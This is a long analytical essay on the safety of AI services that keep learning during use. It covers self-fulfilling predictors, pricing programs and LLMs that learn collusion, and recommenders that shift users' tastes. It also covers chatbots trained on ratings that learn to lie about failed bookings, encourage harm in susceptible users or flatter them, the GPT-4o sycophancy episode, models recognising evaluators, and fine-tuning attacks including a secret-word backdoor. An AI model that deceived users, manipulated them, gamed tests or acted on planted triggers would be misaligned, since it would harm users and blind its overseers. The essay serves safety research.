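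Classifying the four systems only by whether they adapt separates the two that learn from the two that are frozen. But it groups an online predictor with a learner whose training favours changing people's habits over six months, and the difference between those two matters more for safety.

Planning is different from both adaptation and a long horizon. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) contrasts basic reinforcement learning, which learns which actions tend to work, with methods that choose actions by predicting their results. KataGo plans many moves ahead, but its goal concerns only the game. A system that learns from long-run results may not plan at all. If friendly remarks happen to keep people subscribed, training can make them more common without the system representing a subscription. Planning would let the system find strategies it had never tried, such as making a user's project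 hard to move to a competitor's product.

A system can also contribute to agency without adapting. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on an AI safety forum, considers a tool that only produces plans. Because the tool is one of its owner's most useful resources, the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. One commenter replied that a tool told to complete a finite task and stop would have no reason to create something that carried on. The post's author answered that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop limits the planning, but not what happens if someone follows the plan. Both points seem right, and they show why freezing a planner's weights doesn't determine how much agency its owner gains by using it.

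Drexler also puts more weight on how far a system's goal extends than on learning. He recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, observing that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible chess could justify converting every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Writers on AI safety use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that systems with very different final goals can all have reason to stay in existence, gain resources and become more capable. Drexler replies that these subgoals are useful only if the final goal is open-ended in scope and duration. For example, a system with one minute and a fixed budget for its next chess move would waste both by pursuing them.

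### Drexler's levels, and what happens when they merge

Drexler distinguishes three levels in reinforcement learning: the developers' work, the training system, and the agent that training produces. He thinks people confuse these levels when they describe a reinforcement-learning system as an agent that wants reward, as they often do. The training system runs the agent, records what happens and uses rewards to adjust it, but the finished agent does not value those rewards. When DeepMind trained one system on many Atari games, its researchers had to rescale each game's scores to get useful training signals, which would make little sense if the scores measured a single quantity that the agent was trying to accumulate.

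He adds that when training pools experience from many copies, one copy may take an action that lowers its own score because the result will improve the others. Developers keep or discard the training algorithms based on whether they approve of them, which is a different standard from reward. Keeping these levels separate gives people several places to intervene.

Much of this still holds when a service learns online. The program that computes the coding assistant's reward can still be separate from the weights that generate suggestions, and engineers can log the program's output or switch it off. The assistant can also learn from thousands of users without coming to want them to accept its suggestions.

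Developers of a self-updating service have no finished product to inspect between training and use, and the service's behaviour affects its own later training. When Cursor's Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing malformed commands, its checkpoints stayed fixed while in use, so the developers could examine each one and correct the reward. In a self-updating service, the same loophole could keep shaping behaviour until someone noticed it from outside.

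Drexler concedes that "levels can be collapsed" and that the distinctions don't by themselves prevent accidents or abuse. He imagines giving a reinforcement-learning system internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could profit by betting against a company's shares and then manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. That danger comes from the objective and the permissions, and it would remain even if the system's weights were frozen after training.

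Drexler writes that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents" and that coupling separate services might also produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Actor-critic learning shows how this could happen. The critic is trained to predict accurately and the actor to follow the critic's advice. Neither objective includes controlling the world, but together the two choose actions that bring about rewarding states. Kenton and colleagues warn that an analyst who treats only the critic as an agent, and the actor as part of its surroundings, will wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence those states.

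Still, a large system can have tendencies without having a will. Drexler calls these "tropisms", the word biologists use for growth such as a plant's towards light. Software that serves its users well tends to survive because people keep it, and a whole economy tends to gather resources without any central plan. Self-updating services could show the same pattern if operators kept the versions that retained the most users. The effects might resemble self-preservation, but they would result from the operators' choices, which the operators could change.

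### The Predict-O-Matic

People act on a prediction service's answers, so some answers may come true because the service gave them. In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a powerful general-purpose prediction machine, AI safety researcher Abram Demski asks whether training for accuracy would favour such self-fulfilling prophecies. If so, prediction may not be the safest kind of service, although it looks that way because its only objective is to be right.

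Whether a self-updating system counts as an agent depends on how its training works. Suppose a service publishes a forecast p, the probability that a software library will still have a maintainer in a year. Programmers abandon libraries with poor forecasts, so the true probability rises with p. Assume it is 0.2 + 0.6p. The service scores its forecast by squared error, counting the outcome as 1 if the library still has a maintainer and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected error is then 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p².

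| Forecast | True probability once people react | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.2000 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.2500 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.2000 |

Only the 50 per cent forecast is correct, but it has the worst score. The extreme forecasts are wrong by 20 percentage points, but they score better because they make the outcome much easier to predict.

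An ordinary gradient update treats the observed outcome as fixed, as retraining did with the job estimates. Starting from a forecast of 0, it moves the forecast on average towards the true probability of 20 per cent. The higher forecast raises that probability, so the forecast keeps rising until it settles at 50. Trial and error on live users can instead learn to influence the outcome. If the service moves from 50 to 60 per cent, its expected error falls from 0.25 to 0.248, so it keeps the change and continues towards 100. If it had tried 40 first, it would have moved towards 0, driving programmers away from a library that might have survived.

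The policy-gradient formula that Cursor uses for its Tab model also selects outputs for their influence, because it reinforces each output according to the reward measured after people react. Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this problem in general. When forecasts don't affect outcomes, a strictly proper scoring rule gives an honest forecast the best expected score. But for every such rule, people could react in some way that makes a dishonest forecast score better, though a carefully chosen rule can bring the best-scoring forecast very close to the honest one.

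### Replies to the parable

The forum user John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, offered a prize for a clear account of how such a machine could go wrong if it had no special awareness of itself. He argued that a learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data. The machine's model of the world might include a device that makes accurate predictions, but not identify that device as the machine itself. The machine would then have no reason to look for self-fulfilling predictions.

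One commenter, evhub, doubted that a predictor would stay this way. Training tends to favour simple models, and a model that used the same machinery to predict and to represent itself would be simpler than one that stored the information twice. Maxwell answered that having this information isn't the same as recognising oneself in it.

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, found that he and Maxwell were imagining different kinds of training. If the examples are fixed in advance, the machine's answers can't affect them, so training doesn't favour self-fulfilling answers. If the machine instead predicts the real future and then learns from what happens, he expected training to favour versions that take their own influence into account. Maxwell replied that this sounded more like reinforcement learning than the design he had in mind. Finnveden agreed, but added that developers might set up such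 a system believing it was ordinary supervised learning.

That last remark applies closely to self-updating services, which by definition learn from what happens after people have seen their outputs. The qualification from the library example applies to Finnveden's stronger claim that online training will favour influence. He acknowledged that gradient descent calculates each step as if the data stayed constant.

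A predictor can drift into self-fulfilling predictions even if it gets no credit for influencing outcomes. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, gave an example with two outcomes, A and B. If the machine predicts A, then A happens 99 per cent of the time, and if it predicts B, then B always happens. The machine is designed as if its predictions had no effect. It estimates how often each outcome occurs and predicts each with that frequency. If it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5 per cent of the time, so it then predicts B slightly more often. Each complete re-estimate closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap between its current frequency of predicting B and 100 per cent. After about 390 re-estimates, it predicts B 99 per cent of the time, although nobody chose B and the algorithm never compared the benefits of the two outcomes.

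Demski described a similar process with a person who tends to do whatever the machine predicts. The predictions make the person's behaviour more regular, and the machine learns this pattern and strengthens it. In his view, the machine and the person together carry out an optimisation that neither performs alone. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a follow-up to Maxwell's post, finds that the drift could also happen inside one calculation. If the machine simulates a predictor that is simulating another predictor, each layer can bring the answer closer to confirming itself. In the library example, starting from 0, successive layers would give 20, 32, 39 and 44 per cent.

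### What a myopic objective rules out

A myopic objective scores each output only on its immediate result. Developers might use one to stop a service from accepting worse results now to gain influence over people later. Suppose a certain forecast would raise today's error by 0.05 but make people slightly more predictable, lowering the error by 0.01 on each of the next 30 days. An objective that covers the whole period favours that forecast because total error falls by 0.25, while a myopic one discourages it because it counts only today's increase.

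Myopia limits how far ahead a system's influence can improve its score, but the system can still influence the outcome being scored. The library forecaster was myopic in the sense that each score covered a single forecast, yet trial and error still pushed it towards the extremes. To avoid that, its developers would also need an update rule that holds the outcome fixed, or outcomes that its forecasts can't affect. Similarly, an algorithm that tries to lower its policy regret must account for how others respond to it, even over short blocks of rounds.

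The objective also has to be myopic at every level where selection happens. A company might train its forecaster only to reduce its next error, but run several versions at once, each with its own group of users, and keep whichever had the lowest average error over six months. A version whose early forecasts made its users more predictable would then have an advantage, even though no single update rewarded this.

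## Have learning systems been seen to steer the people and rivals they learn from?

Learning systems have steered simulated users and simulated competitors in several experiments, mostly in settings where the experimenters had ensured that steering would benefit the system. There is less evidence from real people. The best-known case is a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users after OpenAI trained it partly on their ratings. It is unclear whether that model changed what anyone wanted or only gave people more of what they already liked.

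### Short-sighted learners under long-sighted selection

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested on a small scale whether selection among short-sighted learners can favour those that influence their own data. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that a learner causes in its own data. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience until the clicks are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change the audience hidden if the learner wouldn't come to act on it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

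The paper uses two small problems, which it calls unit tests, to find out which training methods reveal such incentives. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its score is the squared error. The best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other stops varying in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current error but, if the other number normally has a variance of 1, reduces the average error in the next round by 1. A learner that minimizes only its current error should stay at 0, so any learner that goes above 0.5 fails the test.

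The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. The learners were set to count only the current reward, so they should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means the learner is giving up reward now to improve its own future situation.

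Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was as short-sighted as before, but large populations often failed. In the prisoner's dilemma, they failed because learners were selected by their reward in the latest round. A learner that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so it scores about 0, while a habitual defector scores about −0.5. Selection therefore copies the cooperator. Larger populations failed more often because they were more likely to contain a cooperator by chance.

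The failures weren't peculiar to population-based training. Another outer layer of learning, which summed rewards across rounds, also led to cooperation, but only when the sum covered more than one round.

Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, sometimes failed even without an outer layer. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It had no access to its previous move, and it chose the action it currently rated highest in about 95 per cent of rounds. If it has spent equal time favouring each action, its previous move matches its current one about 90 per cent of the time, so cooperating appears to earn about −0.1 and defecting about −0.4. Cooperating looks better because of this correlation between successive moves, not because of the current move's effect. This is a weaker kind of steering than selection produced, since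 nothing in the method favoured cooperation for its later benefits, but an operator watching the behaviour might not be able to tell the two apart.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. They ran several copies of the environment and moved every learner to a different copy after each round, so that the reward for cooperating went to whichever learner arrived next. With this change, the results of both tests were close to those of ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with very frequent selection. With ten learners and selection after every round, cooperation still reached 20 per cent.

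They then simulated a news site. Users became more interested in the kinds of article they were shown, and came back more often if the top article interested them. The recommender was a small neural network that predicted which kind of article a user would click. Population-based training, which selected among 20 recommenders for accuracy every ten rounds, produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. The audience typically narrowed to one type of user within a few hundred rounds.

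A recommender might shift its audience more just because it is more accurate, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, those from population-based training caused more change than the others, and below it they caused less. Context swapping didn't work well on the news site, which is a serious weakness in a remedy meant for real recommenders.

The experimenters built audience change into this simulated world, so some drift would have occurred under any method. They found that selection increased the drift without any change to the measure of success.

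### Pricing programs that punish a price cut

The designers of the unit tests wanted the learner to ignore its influence, but a pricing program has an incentive to influence its competitors, because its long-run profit depends on what they charge. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) asked in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* whether such programs would learn to keep prices high together without being told to and without communicating.

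They used Q-learning again, but this time with a long horizon. Each program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every price a it could charge in every situation s. After charging a price and earning a profit π, it updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the prices a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. The discount factor δ sets how much the future counts. At 0.95, each round counts for 5 per cent less than the one before.

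In the main experiment, two programs sold similar products that cost 1 to make. With ordinary competition the price would be about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. The programs chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price each had charged, which gives 225 situations and 3,375 table entries. They set prices at random at first and experimented less over time. A session ended when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

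The outcome measure was the profit gain, which is 0 per cent at the competitive profit and 100 per cent at the monopoly profit. It averaged between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of settings.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs that have learned badly may be missing the chance to undercut each other. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one round, then let both return to their learned strategies. When both had been charging 1.78, the second program responded by dropping its price to about 1.54. The first program also kept its price low in the round after the cut, although it chose that price before its rival had responded. In most cases prices returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3 to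 4 per cent on average.

Punishment deters a program only if the program values future profits, and a program needs memory to punish. In control experiments, Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, and the profit gain fell to 16 per cent, about 12 points of which could be due to the coarse list of prices. Programs without memory also priced nearly competitively. Adding competitors reduced collusion without ending it, with a profit gain of 64 per cent for three firms and 56 per cent for four. Collusion fell most when a firm kept entering and leaving the market at random.

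Nobody designed the programs to punish price cuts, but the setup had the conditions for them to learn it: a long horizon, a memory of the rival's price and a rival that responded. Once the programs had learned their strategies, they could keep prices high without further learning. Even two frozen copies could go on punishing price cuts indefinitely.

### Would firms wait for this to happen?

The programs learned very slowly. At the middle of the range of settings, a session lasted 850,000 rounds on average, or about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. For most of that time the programs were trying prices that a sensible shop would avoid, and each program's experiments made it harder for the other to learn.

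den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion*, a working paper from 2022, examined how this kind of Q-learning works and found "no immediate reason for alarm". The version published in *Management Science*, *Artificial Collusion*, finds that the algorithm learns collusive strategies only on timescales that don't matter to the firm's objective. The discount factor makes the point clearly. At 0.95, profit 100 rounds from now counts for only about 0.6 per cent of profit today, so a firm with that objective would gain practically nothing from collusion that arrived after hundreds of thousands of rounds. The paper also objects that the simulations commit the competitors to the same algorithm, whereas a real firm could switch to another if its program was losing money.

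Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Profits began to rise long before learning finished, and a firm could train its program in a simulator before using it. To test how well such training would carry over, they paired trained programs with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent because each original pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The programs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Training in advance therefore helps, but it still leaves tens of thousands of rounds of learning with a live competitor.

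*Autonomous algorithmic collusion* studies Q-learning programs that take turns setting prices as sellers. When they have only a few prices to choose from, the programs converge to collusive strategies. With more prices, they increasingly settle into uneven cycles that still keep prices above the competitive level.

I find the objection about time convincing for this algorithm but less so for pricing software in general, because it depends on how slowly the algorithm learns. We also can't infer much from it about real markets. Petrol stations and online sellers increasingly use pricing software, but as Calvano and colleagues note, firms seldom disclose how it works, and collusion is hard to detect from prices alone. If margins rose after competing stations adopted such software, the programs might have learned to punish price cuts, or their developers might have programmed them to match the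 competitor's price. An investigator with access to the programs could force a price cut and watch the response, and Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities do something like this.

### Language models that set prices

Language models remove much of the delay. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that the earlier programs often needed long training and that competitors might exploit them, two problems that newer systems may avoid. A language model can also take instructions in plain words and work in many markets, which makes it a plausible choice for a real firm.

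Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had large language models set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. In the August 2026 version, Fish and colleagues report that apparently harmless changes to the wording of the instructions substantially affected how high prices went. Methods they developed to analyse the models' behaviour pointed to concern about price wars as one cause. The result extended to auctions.

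*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied language models acting as firms that sell several products and choose how much of each to supply. The models divided the market between them, another familiar way for firms to avoid competing.

These results weaken the link between steering and learning during use. A model trained on text about price wars doesn't need 850,000 rounds to learn that undercutting starts one. An operator could freeze its weights and still see prices rise, and could perhaps lower them again by rewording the instructions. An auditor therefore has to examine the instructions and the record of past prices just as much as the weights.

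### Recommenders that move people's tastes

Competitors can defend themselves by changing their strategies, but users of a recommender may not know that their tastes are changing. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared recommenders that maximise a user's engagement with the next item to those that maximise engagement over a series of items.

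Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes could be represented as directions on a circle. All the users began near 130 degrees. At each step they chose items according to their tastes, which drifted towards whatever they expected the recommender to keep offering. In two regions of the circle, the researchers made users more reliably pick the items they liked best, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users there.

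The long-run recommender drove users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The short-sighted recommender moved them in the same direction, but much less.

To decide whether such a shift was undesirable, Carroll and colleagues also scored the same recommendations against people's initial tastes and against the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They then trained other recommenders on the sum of these two scores and the original one, which penalised them for unusual shifts.

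| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by original tastes | Scored by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender was the best of the four by the usual measure. But the items people ended up enjoying had no value when judged by the tastes they started with. The penalty prevented most of the shift in tastes but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

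A real company can't look up its users' tastes, let alone the tastes they would have had otherwise. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model to infer them from 7,500 past series of choices. A penalised recommender trained on this model did nearly as well as one trained directly on the simulated users, totalling 15.5 on the three scores compared with 16.1. The model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total as 8.9, when it was really 6.3, but still ranked the recommenders correctly.

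These numbers show that a long horizon can give a recommender an incentive to manipulate people, and that a penalty can counter it. They don't measure how often this happens, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting where a recommender with a long horizon would act on the incentive. By keeping the recommender close to people's old tastes, the penalty would also discourage good changes, such as discovering a new kind of music.

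### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings

A chatbot has more ways to influence its users than a recommender does, because it writes what they read. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the current model talked to the users, and training then made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The next round used the updated model. The cycle resembles Cursor's, except that the users are language models instead of programmers.

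The researchers chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

- Users discussed a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to answers that supported it. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users asked the chatbot to book something, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
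- Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they had done it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

The behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Larger models showed it too, including one with 27 billion weights.

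Not everyone rewards harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the conversations about harmful desires with mixed groups of users. Most users in these groups gave good ratings to sound advice, and only a small share would reward the chatbot for encouraging their harmful desires. Even when that share was 2 per cent, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

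Even a small minority of users can influence what the chatbot learns, because it can give different people different answers. Encouraging everyone would lose it the approval of 98 per cent of its users, but encouraging only the other 2 per cent gains their approval without losing anyone else's, so the average rating rises slightly. In the original experiment, the descriptions of the susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint.

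Standard tests were unlikely to detect the harmful behaviour. The chatbot that targeted 2 per cent of users scored the same as before training on published tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. An operator who relied on the scores would have thought the problem was getting smaller.

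The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some situations. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered people away from making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at the destination. This subtler deception earned almost the same reward.

When Williams and colleagues let the trained models write out their reasoning before answering, the models almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, but they are cautious about treating it as evidence of intent to manipulate, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

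The training horizon in these experiments was only one or two exchanges. The results show that a chatbot can learn to deceive someone by optimizing for the next rating alone. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and the harm didn't increase significantly. They think better long-horizon methods would make manipulation more effective.

No real users took part, since repeatedly exposing people to such a chatbot would be expensive and possibly unethical. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others, with real evaluators, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism but doesn't show what share of a real chatbot's users would reward harmful advice, which strongly affects how much harm to expect.

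### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI gave user ratings a larger role in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that reached users on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

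The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also found that the model's memory of past conversations contributed in some cases. In its first statement, also posted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

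OpenAI tested the new version before release. Its scores on prepared questions looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests measured it specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial on live users was a poor check for sycophancy in particular, because it partly relied on the same kind of ratings that had probably helped to cause it.

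The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The episode shows that ratings from real users can push a model towards pleasing them, and that a release process with several kinds of test can miss this. It can't show that learning during use causes flattery, because OpenAI was retraining the model periodically and still had the earlier version to go back to.

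The OpenAI case also does not clearly show steering. OpenAI reports that people liked agreeable answers, but it does not report that the model changed people so that they would give better ratings. A flattering model may well make people more confident in bad ideas, as OpenAI worried, but that could be a side effect of pleasing them. The only evidence on causes is the company's own early judgement about a combination of changes.

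### The conditions under which steering appeared

| Case | What the score rewarded | How far ahead it looked | Was there a response to exploit by design? | Where steering was weak or absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues, unit tests | Low error or high reward | One round for each learner, sometimes more for selection | Yes | Ordinary training, and usually with context swapping |
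| Calvano and colleagues | The firm's own profit | Many rounds | The rival could respond, but nobody programmed the punishments | Programs with no memory or little regard for the future |
| Carroll and colleagues | Engagement | A series of items | Yes | Much weaker with a short horizon or a penalty |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' ratings | One or two exchanges | Yes | Users who didn't reward harmful answers |
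| GPT-4o | Several signals, including real users' ratings | Short-term feedback, by OpenAI's account | No | Steering not established |

In the simulations where a system learned to exploit its influence, it was scored after the other party had reacted, and training or selection made high-scoring behaviour more common. The other party also had to react in a way that raised the score. The chatbots treated most users well because most users didn't reward anything else. Q-learning in the unit test is a partial exception, since a mistake about cause and effect led it to keep cooperating.

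A long horizon mattered a great deal in some cases, but it was not a condition they all shared. It made punishing a competitor worthwhile and greatly increased the recommender's effect on people's tastes. Both strategies give up some reward now for more later. Lying about a booking brings an immediate reward, so a myopic objective does not discourage it.

The systems didn't need to update continuously to steer people or rivals, either. The pricing programs updated after every round, but the chatbots updated in batches, and the language models that set prices could avoid competing by following instructions.

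The failures to find steering are hard to interpret. In the news simulation, only fairly accurate recommenders exploited their influence, and the chatbots' training broke down before it could properly test a longer horizon. A system may not act on an incentive to steer because its training hides the incentive, or because the system isn't yet good enough to exploit it. A service that keeps learning could become good enough without any change to its objective.

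## How long does a safety test stay valid when the model keeps changing?

A self-updating service can pass a safety test today and fail the same test next month, even if nobody changes its objective. If the operator knew how much each update could raise the failure rate, they could calculate how long the result stays valid, which would often be only days. But nobody knows that limit for a large network, and in experiments even harmless training data have weakened models' refusals. Some systems also became less safe while their weights stayed frozen, because their notes or working methods changed.

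### What a clean test establishes

Suppose testers give a frozen coding assistant 3,000 requests, drawn at random from the kinds that users send, and it never suggests insecure code. If its true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of 3,000 secure answers in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

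That still allows many failures. Cursor's Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 400,000 failures a day.

The figure also depends on users' requests staying similar to those in the test. Suppose a new web framework becomes popular and a tenth of all requests involve it. If the assistant fails on 5 per cent of those, its overall failure rate could rise to about 0.6 per cent, even though its weights haven't changed.

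An attacker can deliberately make the test result irrelevant. Suppose the assistant always fails on one odd phrasing, which appears in 1 of every 2,000 ordinary requests. The test has a 22 per cent chance of never including that phrasing. An attacker who discovers it can use it in every request and make the assistant fail every time. The 0.1 per cent figure doesn't limit how often the assistant fails under attack, just as KataGo's record against ordinary players didn't predict its losses to the ring attack.

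### How updates wear the figure down

Now let the assistant update its weights 12 times a day, which is about Tab's pace, and assume that no update changes the probability of failure by more than 0.0001 (0.01 percentage points). After n updates, the failure rate could be as high as

0.001 + 0.0001n

| Time since the test | Updates | Highest possible failure rate | Typical drift if rises and falls are equally likely |
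|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 day | 12 | 0.22% | 0.03 points |
| 1 week | 84 | 0.94% | 0.09 points |
| 30 days | 360 | 3.7% | 0.19 points |

An operator who could accept a failure rate of 1 per cent would have to test again after 90 updates, or seven and a half days.

The third column shows the worst case, in which every update makes the service less safe by the full amount. If each update is as likely to improve safety as to reduce it, most of the changes cancel out. Real updates could follow either pattern. Quirks in one day's data should partly offset quirks in the next day's, but a steady pressure, such as programmers' preference for shortcuts that run on the first try, won't cancel out.

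The weak point in the calculation is the limit of 0.0001. A small step in the weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, and an operator can't easily measure a change that small by testing. Testers would need roughly 800,000 trials on each version to tell a failure rate of 0.10 per cent from one of 0.11 per cent.

### The Oxford argument

Developers now train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it, so the model that a government institute examines is the one that people use. A January 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that if the model learns from its users, the institute's report describes a model that no longer exists. The essay gives the example of CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes its tests and then changes over six months in one of three ways.

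In the first scenario, testers judge CodeBot's abilities to be limited. Security researchers then discuss software vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them.

In the second, its refusals weaken. Some users object when CodeBot refuses, saying they test systems for a living, and many of them are telling the truth. If updates reward CodeBot for satisfying users, it learns over thousands of conversations to give in more easily, even though nobody has attacked it.

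In the third, CodeBot learns to recognise tests. Evaluators tend to write formal, systematic questions, and CodeBot becomes more cautious with these than in casual use, so the tests no longer measure how it treats ordinary users.

These scenarios are based on reasoning rather than observation, and according to the essay, continual learning in frontier models is still some way off. The essay also explains why an institute can't simply test all the time. The tests would become part of the data CodeBot learns from, and CodeBot might learn to pass them without becoming safer. After an accident, investigators would struggle to separate the effects of the original training from those of later learning.

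The essay overestimates how long evaluations of frozen models stay valid when it assumes they last until the next release, because requests and attackers can change sooner. Its three scenarios are not equally well supported, and experiments bear most directly on the second.

### Harmless lessons that weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a model can stop refusing harmful requests while learning something unrelated. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and gave them 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

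One of the training sets was Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. A single pass through it raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent in Llama-2. Refusals on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than refusals on other subjects, so a test that left out those four would have missed much of the change.

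Deliberate attacks raised the failure rate far more. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised its rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. In Llama-2, five gradient steps on ten such examples raised the rate from 0.3 to 50 per cent. That is about 10 percentage points per step, or 1,000 times the limit assumed in the calculation above. The comparison is loose because Qi and colleagues measured failures only on harmful instructions, while the calculation averages over all user requests. But their rate is the relevant one for an attacker, who sends harmful instructions.

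Filtering the data would not have stopped every attack. Qi and colleagues wrote another ten examples in which the model called itself an absolutely obedient agent and carried out harmless requests. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them, but training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0 to as much as 87.3 per cent.

When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety, which is a bad sign for online learners. They also built a model that could pass a safety test while remaining dangerous. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that each contained three secret words, and on 100 refusals without those words. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2 per cent on the ordinary test and 63.3 per cent when they added the words.

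The third Oxford scenario would look like this to an outside observer, although Qi and colleagues planted the trigger themselves. The chatbots that learned to target 2 per cent of their users came closer to developing this behaviour on their own, but neither experiment shows a system learning to recognise its evaluators.

### Treating the loss as forgetting

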